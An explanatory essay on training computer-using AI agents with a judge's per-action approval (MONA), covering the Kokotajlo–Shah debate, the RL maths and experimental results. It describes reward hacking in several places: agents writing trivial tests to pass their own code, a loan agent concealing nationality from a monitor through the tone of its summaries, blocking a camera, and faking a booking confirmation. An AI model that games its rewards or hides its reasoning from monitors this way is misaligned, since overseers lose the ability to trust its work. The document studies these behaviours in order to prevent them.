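# Training a general computer-using agent with a judge's reward for each action: method, debate, evidence and cost

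## The proposal and the background it needs

A computer-using agent is an AI model that operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, or through equivalent commands. Developers usually build one from a large language model that can also read images, then improve it with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the agent attempts many tasks, some procedure scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score commonly depends on how the task turned out.

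In January 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, outlined a different source for the score in a comment on the Alignment Forum, and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied. In the scheme they discussed, a supervisor scores each action by reasoning about whether it looks good, perhaps after one model has argued for the action and another against it. The agent is never rewarded for the action's later results. "Supervisor" here means the whole procedure that produces the score, whether people, models or both carry it out, and "judge" means the person or model within that procedure who gives the score.

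The proposal is meant to make agents safer. An agent rewarded for results may achieve them, or appear to, in a way its designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Some of these strategies involve many actions that each look harmless, and a capable agent might find one that no human would recognise. Rewarding only actions whose purpose a supervisor can understand in advance gives the agent no incentive to pursue such strategies. The obvious worry is that the supervisor may reward actions that look good but are useless.

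Shah used the example of an agent that books a restaurant table. Suppose it is told to book a table for four on Friday at seven.

### The agent's loop

Simon Willison, a software developer, describes AI agents as language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In computer use, the model receives the instruction, a record of what it has done so far and a screenshot at the start of each turn. It then writes a short thought, for example that the booking form is set to two guests and needs changing, followed by one basic action, such as a click. An ordinary program carries out the action, waits for the page to settle and sends the model a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on the number of actions. The sequence of screens and actions is called a trajectory. For the restaurant booking, it might contain thirty basic actions, from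 opening the site to confirming the reservation.

This is a small errand by the standards of 2026. Willison describes a class of general agents that automate anything a person can do on a computer, and quotes Ethan Mollick's guide to AI tools on systems that do "the equivalent of many hours of real human work in one go". Such agents still make odd choices. One that Andon Labs put in charge of a café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs, although the kitchen had no stove.

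### One result, thirty actions

An outcome reward for the booking is easy to define. After the last action, a program checks the restaurant's records for a table for four on Friday at seven. If it finds one, the reward is 1; otherwise it is 0. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, teaching material on how developers train language models from feedback, gives an even simpler example, in which a model adds up the primes below 20 and a program checks whether the answer is 77. The lecture contrasts this with a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no definitive answer, so the score has to reflect learned preferences about clarity and completeness. Computer work includes many tasks whose results a program can check this way, such as the booking, and many whose results it can't, such as tidying an inbox or picking a restaurant somebody's mother would like.

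The algorithm must then turn the score into a change in the model. In the family of methods that developers mostly use for language models, the change that one action contributes to the model's parameters θ is proportional to

A × ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s)

Here s is all the input the agent had when it acted, a is the action it took, and π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s) is the probability the model gave to that action. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more probable. The advantage, A, measures how much better the action did than expected, so training makes the action more probable when A is positive and less probable when A is negative. The proposal keeps this formula but changes where A comes from.

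With an outcome reward, A comes from a single number at the end, and all thirty actions share it. Suppose the booking fails because the agent left the party size at two. Twenty-nine actions were sensible, yet the algorithm makes all thirty less likely. Deciding which actions deserve the credit or the blame is the credit assignment problem, and a little arithmetic shows its size. If the agent gets each action right 95 percent of the time, and any mistake ruins the booking, then 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21 percent, of attempts succeed. An average failed attempt contains about two wrong actions and twenty-eight right ones, and training pushes down all of them. For a weaker agent that gets each action right 80 percent of the time, about one attempt in 800 succeeds, so nearly every attempt returns 0 and teaches nothing. (Real agents can often go back and correct a mistake, so these figures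 exaggerate.)

Training on outcome reward deals with this through repetition. Over thousands of attempts, the agent succeeds more often when it corrects the party size than when it doesn't, and the difference gradually becomes distinguishable from noise. Running so many attempts is expensive, but a considerable advantage is that nobody needs to understand in advance why an action helps.

A process reward is given for a single step, the stretch of behaviour that receives one score. For now, a step is one basic action. The judge reads the instruction, the history and the screen, then gives a proposed click on the party-size menu a 1 and a click on the gift-card page a 0. Thirty actions now receive thirty scores, and forgetting the party size lowers the score only at the point where the agent forgot it. The supervisor now does the credit assignment. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah point out in *MONA*,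 the blog post behind the January exchange, that people who design rewards already do this informally. They give extra reward to actions that seem useful for later, because human knowledge makes credit assignment simpler.

The proposal requires process rewards that Farquhar and colleagues call approval, meaning evaluations of how useful a step looks for the future, made without checking what followed. A developer could instead score the click on the party-size menu by letting the agent finish the booking a hundred times from that point and counting the successes. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such scores because they depend on outcomes, even though each score applies to a single step. The evaluation may be as elaborate as resources allow. Farquhar and colleagues' examples include the agent's own explanation of the action, a language model's assessment and thousands of hours of human research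 into the likely consequences.

### Comparing candidate actions

The algorithm needs something to compare each score with, because if the judge approves nearly everything, approval is no sign of a good action. One common solution is to draw several answers from the model for the same situation and compare each answer's score with the group's average. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced this method in 2024 as group relative policy optimization.

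On the restaurant's home page, for example, the model is sampled eight times and proposes eight actions: three clicks on "Book a table", two on "Menu", one scroll down the page, one click on "Gift cards" and one attempt to type into the newsletter box. The judge gives a reward of 1 to each click on "Book a table" and 0 to each of the other five actions, so the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Each rewarded action therefore has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625, and each of the others has 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. The advantages add up to zero, so the update moves probability from the five towards the three. Many versions also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here about 0.484, which gives roughly +1.29 and −0.77.

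When the judge approves all eight candidates, or none, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that screen. General leniency does no harm by itself, because adding the same bonus to all eight scores leaves the advantages unchanged. But if the judge favours a particular kind of action, such as those that come with confident explanations, those actions repeatedly score above the mean and the agent drifts towards them.

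The same method works with outcome reward, but the eight samples are then eight complete attempts at the booking. If three of them end with a table, every action in those three attempts gets +0.625, including any pointless visit to the gift-card page, and every action in the other five gets −0.375. Approval also has a practical advantage, because a judge that does not look at consequences can score eight candidate clicks when the software carries out only one of them. Comparing eight outcomes requires eight attempts, which on a live website could mean several real bookings.

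### From approval-directed agents to process supervision

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the underlying idea in 2014 and called it approval-directed agents. At each decision, such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It does not search for actions that bring about some goal. If it clicks "Book a table", that is because the overseer would see where the click leads and rate it highly. Later consequences affect the agent's choice only through the overseer's expected rating.

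Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI assistant for reading scientific literature, made a broader case for supervising process in April 2022. It described a spectrum from systems optimised end to end, with supervision of final results, to systems built from steps that people can understand, with supervision of the reasoning in each step. People already rely on process where they cannot test results. Engineers had no track record of a hundred earlier telescopes by which to judge the James Webb Space Telescope, but they expected it to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan. One of Ought's examples, a system that advises on business decisions, is close to the later proposal. Developers could train it on the returns that followed its advice, or they could train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools to examine them, considers good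 before seeing the results.

Ought gave two reasons to prefer process. First, some of the most important tasks, such as forecasting over decades or setting policy, don't produce outcomes soon enough to train on. Second, when there are outcomes, a capable system will eventually learn to game the way people measure them. The first reason doesn't apply to the restaurant booking, whose outcome arrives within minutes and is easy to check, so the case for approval there depends on the second.

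Ought conceded that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any one metric, and that computer vision and language processing had both begun with structured systems and then abandoned them for end-to-end ones. A reader of the post objected that whoever runs a process-based system will face strong pressure to optimise it for the final metric, and that nothing in the argument explains why they would resist. This seems to be the real difficulty, because it applies even if every claim about safety is true.

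The first experiments on this question were in mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared two methods on grade-school problems: supervising only the final answer and supervising the steps. Supervising only the final answer produced about as many correct answers and needed fewer labels. But models needed feedback on the steps, or a learned imitation of it, to reach those answers by sound reasoning. Compared with the previous best results, the team's best system lowered the share of wrong final answers from 16.8 to 12.7 percent, and the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0 to 3.4 percent.

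Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a larger benefit six months later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition problems, and the team used these marks to train a process reward model, which scores single steps. They had a language model write up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem and used the reward model to pick one. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent when they used a model trained only on final answers and 69.6 percent when they took the most common answer.

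Current models far exceed those scores, and the results were only ever suggestive for computer use. Lightman and colleagues used their judge to choose among finished solutions, not to train the solver, so the experiment gives little evidence about an agent that spends a long training run learning to take actions the judge scores highly. Computer actions are also harder to judge than algebra. A careful reader can tell from the page whether a line of algebra is valid, but whether a click on "Reserve" is a good action depends on what the website does next, which the judge has to guess.

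In an online discussion in 2023, Christiano described process-based RL, a version of the idea much closer to Kokotajlo's. The reward for an action depends on an overseer's evaluation of it, not on the consequences of carrying it out. The overseer might first read a justification, follow a debate about the action or consult AI assistants. Christiano thought this about as risky as training a model to imitate people, and more likely to produce a competitive system. He also saw a good chance that it would still fall short and that developers would have to reintroduce outcomes carefully. His opponent in the discussion objected that if the overseer talks an action over with a large group of people and assistants, the action already affects that conversation, and the agent earns reward for those effects. This hardly matters for a booking, but it matters more as the deliberation grows, because a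 longer debate gives a persuasive proposal more opportunities to sway the participants.

The idea spread largely by word of mouth and was sometimes distorted. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes says he learned of it from Holden Karnofsky, who had it mainly from Christiano and cited Ought. Byrnes understood what Karnofsky meant only after a 7,000-word comment thread. The idea is confusing partly because "process supervision" also covers methods that score individual steps but still credit each step with the rewards of later ones.

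### The January 2025 exchange

Google DeepMind published *MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues, on 22 January 2025. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a method that trains each step only on its own reward and relies on the supervisor's approval to account for later consequences. The experiments used short coding and loan-assessment tasks and a simple grid world. Kokotajlo asked what the method would look like for a general-purpose computer-using agent, which is what the first human-level AI systems might be.

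Kokotajlo offered a sketch, warning that he probably did not understand the method. The agent does many things on a computer, and at each step the trainers set its reward by "how good its action looks to some supervisor-process". The supervisor does not see what the action led to, so it can only reason about whether the action will help. Kokotajlo imagined three models, one arguing for the action, one arguing against it and one judging, with 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning for every basic action. The judge's evaluation directly determines the agent's reward.

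He also raised the first objection, that such a training run might "basically hack the judges" and produce actions that look good to them but accomplish nothing. He suggested that the problem might fade above a certain level of ability, or that the judges could be copies of the agent with more time to think, so that they improved along with it.

Shah thought the description of the set-up was reasonable but the worry was exaggerated for an agent of modest ability. If an inattentive judge approves a click on "Menu" when the agent should have clicked "Book", the sensible action on the next screen is to go back. The judge can see the history, so it should approve going back, and it is unlikely to make the same mistake again straight away. The agent would be somewhat inefficient and sometimes click the wrong link, but it would still book the table. This argument is persuasive for random, reversible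 errors, but it does not cover a judge that makes the same error on every visit, or a click that commits the user to a non-refundable deposit.

Shah also thought debate was unnecessary for such a weak agent, because an ordinary human overseer, or perhaps a single language model, would be enough. He preferred larger steps and a supervisor that sees the immediate result of each one. Another participant, who was considering agents at or slightly above human level, kept debate in the sketch and added a human rater for the judge to learn from.

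Another reader asked why anyone would train an agent for the restaurant task when the supervising model could choose the clicks itself. Shah answered that if this were enough, somebody would already have released such a product, and agreed that the booking was not the most interesting use of the method. Approval training adds little if the judge can recognise a good action only when it could have proposed the same one. It is useful when recognising good actions is easier than proposing them, because the agent can then find actions that the judge would not have proposed but can recognise as good.

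Caleb Biddulph, who also co-wrote the MONA paper, suggested an alternative in the same thread that still ties reward partly to results. In this method, which Biddulph calls incremental steering, a strong model writes a step, a weaker model continues from there, and the strong model receives whatever reward the weaker one earns. This encourages the strong model to write steps that the weaker one can use. Biddulph thought the method would need more attempts to learn from and that the strong model might learn to manipulate the weaker one.

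Kokotajlo's last objection was that if the scheme worked, it should be a very scalable way to build computer-using agents, and he asked why companies had not adopted it. Shah declined to speculate about companies in public, except to say he doubted that any of them was competent enough to have found every good idea. He added that MONA would often score worse than ordinary RL on the reward the trainers observe, and that a developer probably would not want it yet because there was little serious reward hacking at the time. He took no position on whether an agent trained by approval would match one trained on outcomes.

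## Rewarding each step without crediting later results

In the January exchange, Kokotajlo also asked whether MONA just meant using process-based feedback and no outcome-based feedback. Shah replied that it also meant not propagating rewards backwards in time. The two choices are partly separate, so a developer can easily make one and believe they have made both.

One choice is whether the feedback comes from the result of the booking or from a judge's evaluation of each click. The other is whether training reinforces only the step that earned a score or also the steps before it, on the grounds that they made the score possible. The two choices are independent, so there are four combinations.

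| | Reward flows back to earlier steps | Each step keeps only its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback from outcomes** | Ordinary RL on the finished booking | A frozen model finishes the booking from each click, and the result is that click's score |
| **Feedback from evaluation** | A judge scores each click, and earlier clicks share the credit for later scores | MONA |

RL on outcomes is still the usual way to train agents. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to make it more precise by estimating how much credit each step deserves. These estimates come from the rewards that followed the step, so they also depend on what the agent did next, how the software responded and how long the attempt lasted. *AdaStep* gives an estimate less weight when later chance events explain most of its variation. This makes the credit more accurate, but it is still calculated from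 the result.

A score for a single step can also be based on the outcome. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) surveys recent work, including TRACE, a method that rewards each turn according to the probability that a frozen model (one that training leaves unchanged) assigns to the known correct answer. TRACE therefore needs an answer key to score each turn.

The setup most easily mistaken for MONA combines a judge's score for each action with credit that flows back from later scores to earlier actions. Even if the judge evaluates every click carefully, the agent still learns to make early clicks that raise its later scores. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such training rewards a process that both looks good and achieves a high final reward, so the agent can still learn undesired strategies that nobody detects. They used this kind of training as the "ordinary RL" in their experiments.

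### What each method maximises

Let s<sub>i</sub> be the situation at step i, a<sub>i</sub> the action the agent takes there, r(s<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>) the reward for it, and T the last step. At every step, ordinary RL favours the action that maximises

r(s<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>) + E[ γ r(s<sub>i+1</sub>, a<sub>i+1</sub>) + γ<sup>2</sup> r(s<sub>i+2</sub>, a<sub>i+2</sub>) + … + γ<sup>T−i</sup> r(s<sub>T</sub>, a<sub>T</sub>) ]

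E stands for the average over the ways the attempt might continue. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An action that earns no reward itself can therefore be the best choice if it leads to later rewards, which is how ordinary RL produces agents that seem to plan.

If γ is zero, only the first term remains. The agent then takes whatever pays most immediately, which would be useless for the booking if the only reward came with the finished reservation. MONA keeps the short horizon but changes the reward, so that each step maximises

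r<sup>I</sup>(s<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>) + r<sup>A</sup>(s<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>)

The instantaneous reward, r<sup>I</sup>, is the task reward for the step itself. The approval, r<sup>A</sup>, is the supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the attempt. Kokotajlo's sketch uses only the judge's score as reward, which amounts to setting r<sup>I</sup> to zero.

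This method requires a small change to a training program. The agent makes its attempts as before, but the program then cuts each attempt into one-step episodes, adds the judge's approval to each step's reward, and applies the usual update.

Suppose that Friday at seven is full, and that the trainers check success by searching the user's inbox for a confirmation. The agent can join the waiting list, or it can send the user a message that resembles a confirmation and, some clicks later, mark the task as finished. The judge gives joining the waiting list 0.7, and gives sending the message 0.3 because it seems odd but probably harmless. The final check adds a reward of 1 if it finds a confirmation, which happens every time after the message and 20 percent of the time after joining the list. If the other steps score the same either way and γ is 1, ordinary RL values the message at 0.3 + 1 = 1.3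 and the waiting list at 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, so it reinforces sending the message. MONA uses only the judge's scores for the two actions, so it reinforces joining the list. This works even if the judge doesn't recognise the message as a trick, as long as it sees no good reason for sending it.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show how an action affects later states and rewards. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could get more reward by controlling it. In the diagram, a path of arrows then leads from the action, through the quantity, to a reward that counts in the agent's objective.

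By the theorem, when a MONA agent takes action a<sub>i</sub>, it has a control incentive over s<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>i</sub><sup>I</sup> and r<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>, but not over any of the later states s<sub>i+1</sub>, …, s<sub>T</sub> or the later rewards r<sub>i+1</sub>, …, r<sub>T</sub>. An ordinary RL agent has a control incentive over all the states and rewards from step i to the end. (In these diagrams, s<sub>i</sub> already includes the effect of a<sub>i</sub>.)

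The proof traces the arrows in a causal diagram. In ordinary RL, an action affects the current state, which affects the next one, and so on, and the rewards at all of these steps count toward the action. In MONA, the states affect each other in the same way, but only the current step's reward counts, so an action's effects on later states can't change the reward the agent gets for it.

The agent still has an incentive to influence its current approval, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. MONA therefore removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacks but not for single-step ones. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns a high reward alone. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that earn a high return only in combination, such as sending the false confirmation and then marking the task as finished. Farquhar and colleagues count removing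 the multi-step incentive as progress because one action gives an agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation, and because developers can choose steps small enough to limit the damage each can do.

The distinction matters more now than it did in January 2025, when Shah saw little serious reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk organization, describes agents that often hard-code answers to the automated tests that check their work, or exploit the tests themselves. If an agent submits a whole program as one step, hard-coding the answers is a single-step hack, and MONA gives no protection against it. Tampering with the tests first and submitting the program later is the kind of plan MONA is designed to discourage.

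Removing the incentive for a behaviour does not guarantee that an agent will never do it. A trained agent might have picked up goals that differ from its reward, reason about them while working, and take an action that commits its later steps to its own plan. Each step of a harmful plan might also happen to be the one that looks best to the supervisor. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent that stumbles on a hack in this way is much less dangerous than one being trained towards it.

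### Horizons between one step and the whole attempt

A developer can also choose a horizon between the two extremes. In the variant that Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia, each action maximises the expected value of

r<sup>I</sup>(s<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>) + γ r<sup>I</sup>(s<sub>i+1</sub>, a<sub>i+1</sub>) + … + γ<sup>M</sup> r<sup>I</sup>(s<sub>i+M</sub>, a<sub>i+M</sub>) + r<sup>A</sup>(s<sub>i+M+1</sub>, a<sub>i+M+1</sub>)

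The agent now gets credit for the task's rewards at the current step and the next M steps, and the supervisor's approval accounts for everything after that. Rewards beyond this window don't count at all in the objective, whereas lowering γ would discount later rewards gradually, so a large enough reward far in the future could still matter. Rewards beyond the window can still have an indirect effect, because they shape how the agent will behave at later steps inside the window, and that behaviour changes the current action's expected reward. Farquhar and colleagues regard this effect as hard to predict but probably milder than that of optimising for the distant rewards directly.

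A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more scope for multi-step hacks, but both tendencies have exceptions. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and collects 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead pursues a tempting reward and ends with a total of −91.

### If the approval were perfect

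Looking only one step ahead need not make an agent worse at its task. Suppose r<sup>A</sup> equals the expected total of later rewards when the agent takes this action and then acts as well as possible. Then r<sup>I</sup> + r<sup>A</sup> is the action's full long-run value. Choosing the action with the highest value at every step is optimal by the Bellman optimality criterion, a standard result in RL. Farquhar and colleagues use this to prove that, for any task, there is some approval signal with which MONA finds an optimal policy.

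A real supervisor doesn't need the exact values. The agent takes the action with the highest total, so it makes the same choices as long as the supervisor's approval ranks the best action first on every screen, even if the numbers are far too high. The supervisor's ranking therefore limits what the agent can achieve.

The total loss from mistakes in the ranking is the sum, over an attempt, of how much worse each chosen action is than the best action available at that point. If each of thirty actions lowers the chance of a correct booking by one percentage point, the agent's success rate is thirty points lower than it could be. A reversible mistake, such as the click on "Menu" in Shah's example, adds almost nothing to the total.

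Farquhar and colleagues prove a related result for an imperfect supervisor. If the approval for each action accurately gives the return the supervisor would achieve by taking over after it, the agent that MONA produces does at least as well as the supervisor from every situation, because at each step it can pick a better action than the supervisor would. This is the formal basis for thinking that the method could produce agents better than their overseers, whereas a model that only imitated its supervisor could at best equal it.

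Both results measure success by the reward the trainers observe. In the false-confirmation example, the message does raise the observed reward, so a supervisor whose approval equalled the long-run observed reward would approve of it. MONA is useful for safety only where the supervisor's ranking differs from the observed reward and is closer to what the designers wanted.

### Tests that make the code easy

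Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings and presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. In each setting they trained one agent with ordinary RL and another with MONA, using the same rewards for both. The only difference was whether earlier actions were credited with rewards from later steps.

In the first setting, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was given a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to pass them. A separate copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but nothing rewarded tests for covering the difficult cases. The code was scored by how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The team used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

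Both agents were making fewer obvious mistakes after 300 to 400 rounds of training. After about 500, the ordinary RL agent had begun to cheat openly. When asked for code that sorts a list, it repeated the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and then submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary RL agent switched to functions that returned a constant.

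Over ten runs of each method, ordinary RL earned the higher observed reward, but MONA's code did better on tests the agent had not written. Both agents tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced them, because it credited them with the points that the code earned later. MONA did not remove the single-step hack in this setting, which is to write code that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues saw this hack in some cases, although the penalty for long code outweighed the reward it gained.

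### Hidden nationality in loan decisions

In the second setting, the same model decided on loan applications in two steps. It first summarised an application, then accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only its own summary. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that the correct answer agreed with the applicant's cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) in 70 percent of cases and with the applicant's nationality in every case. They wanted an agent that ignored nationality. A separate model rated from 0 to 10 how much each summary discussed or hinted at nationality, and the agent lost up to 1 point depending on the rating. It gained 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 for an incorrect one. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

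The agent trained with ordinary RL scored well above 0.4, close to a perfect score, and the monitor barely penalized either agent. To find out how the ordinary RL agent scored so high, the team changed only the nationality on each application. Its results became much worse, so its decisions depended on nationality even though its summaries did not mention it. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 and showed no such dependence.

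The ordinary RL agent hid the information in the tone of the summary. In one example, the applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application described a Welsh woman, whom the data marked for acceptance, the agent wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When it described an English woman with the same finances, whom the data marked for rejection, the agent stressed how little disposable income she had. In other cases the agent made an application look weaker by dwelling on missing information, such as credit history, which no application in the experiment included.

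A mistake by the team suggests that the monitor did not cause this concealment. The April 2025 version of the paper reports that in one experiment they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitoring reward, so the agent gained points for discussing nationality. The result hardly changed, and the ordinary RL agent still left nationality out of the text and conveyed it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality, so the agent rarely mentioned it during training, and training reinforced the hidden approach instead. An agent may therefore conceal its reasons even when nobody has penalised it for stating them.

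The team also tested how much the hack depended on coordination between the two steps. They gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and compared its decisions with the agent's own. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, which means the biased summaries would have swayed almost any reader. Later the agent did considerably better than the copy because it had learned to interpret its own hints. Ordinary RL therefore first produced a hack that needed little coordination, and then a multi-step one.

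### Two boxes and a camera

The third setting was a game on a four-by-four grid, where Farquhar and colleagues could vary the optimization horizon. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points for each move, up to a limit of 50 moves. The designers want it to push only one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when the camera detects a box going in. However, the agent can first block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole for 2 points.

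To create the approval, the team computed a policy that plays the game as intended. They scored each action by that policy's expected performance afterwards, then added random noise to imitate a less reliable supervisor. With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, which is MONA, the agent delivered one box and stopped, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera.

As noise made the approval less accurate, the one-step agent became more likely to fail at the task. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to succeed because they could learn more from the real reward. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. With no approval at all, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the game, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. This suggests that a very poor supervisor can be worse for safety than none.

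The team also varied how many boxes the agent needed to block the camera. When the hack required more boxes, it appeared only at longer horizons, so developers could safely have chosen a longer horizon than when it required fewer. But they would have to know in advance how complicated the hack was, which in practice they don't.

MONA might have prevented hacking only because the agent never discovered it. To rule this out, the team started one experiment with an agent that already blocked the camera every time. Under MONA, this agent stopped blocking the camera about as quickly as an agent trained from scratch learned the intended behaviour.

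*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the training runs with neural networks, taken from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. The agent trained with ordinary RL hacked in 91.5 percent of games and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent.

### Why approval must not come from outcomes

An engineer who wants better approval might be tempted to let another model finish the task and base the approval on the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. The agent wrote a summary, a frozen model made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was otherwise the same as in MONA, so the summary received no reward from the agent's own later step.

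The hack returned because the agent learned to put the applicant's nationality into the tone of the summary, and the frozen model responded to the tone without being trained to. An agent scored this way has no incentive to cooperate with its own later steps, but it does have a strong incentive to influence whichever model takes over. In the booking example, a frozen model that found the false confirmation in the inbox might well mark the task as finished, and the agent would earn a high score for having sent it. Biddulph had the same worry about incremental steering.

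There are many ways to construct approval between a judge's unaided prediction and a measured result. Farquhar and colleagues discuss six, which they rank from most to least safe:

| How the supervisor forms the approval | Applied to one click in the booking | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict how the supervisor itself would finish | The judge considers whether the click would help it to complete the booking | Rejects useful actions that the supervisor could not follow up |
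| 2. Predict the action's value if the agent continues | The judge estimates how useful the click will be to the agent, without watching it continue | Rewards only actions whose value the judge can see |
| 3. Ask a more powerful predictor | A prediction market or research team forecasts the result | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and report only a high reward |
| 4. Let the supervisor finish the task | The judge completes the booking on a copy of the website | The agent may nudge the judge into completing a hack |
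| 5. Let the agent finish in a simulator | The agent completes the booking on a copy of the website | Much the same incentives as ordinary RL, apart from features that the copy lacks |
| 6. Let the agent finish in reality | The supervisor turns the real result into a score for the click | Identical to ordinary RL |

They expect the second method to be the right one in many cases. A judge that reads the history and reasons about a proposed click before scoring it fits this description. But a judge that becomes much better at forecasting than the people who rely on it starts to resemble the third method. It might correctly predict that the false confirmation will earn a high reward and give it a high score, and the people who trust the score would not know why it was high. So a developer who improves the judge also has to make sure that it evaluates what the designers want, rather than merely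 predicting the reward from the final check.

### Learned approval in place of a perfect judge

In the grid game, the approval came from a policy that had already solved the problem. In March 2026 Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples. Heath trained one simple classifier to estimate the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour and another to estimate the probability that it was part of hacking, then used the difference between the two estimates as the reward.

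The best version never hacked, but it delivered a single box as intended in only 11.9 percent of games, compared with 99.9 percent for the original approval. Heath attributes the gap to insufficient training. This version trained for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, and most of the settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that can barely play has little opportunity to cheat. The absence of hacking may therefore show only that the approval was too weak to teach the agent anything. With longer training, the agent could learn to play as intended, or it could start hacking again.

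Heath's classifiers also depended on knowing which behaviour counted as hacking. The game's designers knew this because they had built the hack themselves, but supervisors would not know it for the strategies MONA most needs to handle, which are the ones they don't recognise. The experiment is better evidence that a working approval signal is hard to learn than that a learned signal is safe.

### The distance to computer use

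None of these agents operated a computer. The two experiments with language models lasted two steps, and approval in them required checking only whether a test was valid or whether a summary mentioned nationality. A judge for a computer-using agent has to rank actions on every screen of a long task, and the losses from its mistakes add up.

The experiments trained the agents on results as well as approval. In the second step, the coding agent was rewarded for passing tests and the loan agent for making the correct decision. MONA allows this because the reward arrives in the step that earned it. Kokotajlo's scheme has no such reward at any step, so the MONA agents' improvement during training is weak evidence that a judge's opinion would be enough by itself. When a reader asked whether MONA could find actions that the overseer would not have chosen, Shah pointed to the agents' rising true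 performance, but acknowledged that part of it came from feedback that no AI judge had supplied.

In the grid game, the approval was the correct value plus random noise, so the game did not test what happens when a judge consistently favours one kind of action. The agent also could not address the judge in words.

Farquhar and colleagues also chose settings where hacking would appear and be easy to measure. This is a sensible way to test whether a remedy works, but it can't show how often computer-using agents would find multi-step hacks, or how much useful behaviour MONA would prevent on tasks without them. In one setting that they left out of the main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents experimented with this, and in some cases signalled their limits through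 opening bids of 0.0001 or 0.01, but they always went back to competing. Because ordinary RL had not learned the hack, the setting could not test whether MONA would prevent it.

The team had tried more realistic tasks at the start of the project. Shah said even ordinary multi-step RL was very hard to get working on language models at the time, though he expected it had since become easier. By January 2025 the core team had moved on to other work, and he hoped others would run tests on more realistic tasks.

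## How large a step is and what the supervisor sees

In the MONA experiments with language models, each task divided naturally into two steps, such as writing the tests and then writing the code. Work on a computer has no such obvious division. A developer must decide how many clicks and keystrokes share one reward, and whether the supervisor scores them before or after seeing their effect on the screen.

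### One click, one form or one booking

In Kokotajlo's sketch, each basic action gets its own score. A basic action is about ten tokens, roughly enough to specify a click on one button. Shah recommended much larger steps of perhaps a hundred actions each. The restaurant booking takes about thirty actions, so the whole errand would fit into one of Shah's steps.

Farquhar and colleagues set two upper limits on the size of a step. It should be no larger than the designers can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than a step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. They expect the second limit to be loose for weak agents. For agents far more capable than people, it may be very tight, and nobody knows where it would lie. Many environments also have a natural step size, such as one turn of dialogue or one request to a website.

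If a step is one click, the judge gives the booking thirty scores. The agent can't hide much in a single click, but the judge has to guess what the click is for. For example, opening the party-size menu is useful only if the agent then chooses four.

If a step is as large as one completed form, the booking might have four steps: finding the booking page, filling in the form, submitting it and reporting back to the user. Filling in the form is probably the easiest to judge, because the judge can compare the date, time and party size on the screen with the instruction. But the ten or so actions that filled it in share one score. If the party size is wrong, training also discourages the correct entry of the date, so the credit assignment problem returns on a smaller scale.

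If the whole booking is one step, the judge reads a record of thirty actions and gives a single score. MONA then has no rewards from later steps to exclude, so it becomes ordinary RL with that score as the reward.

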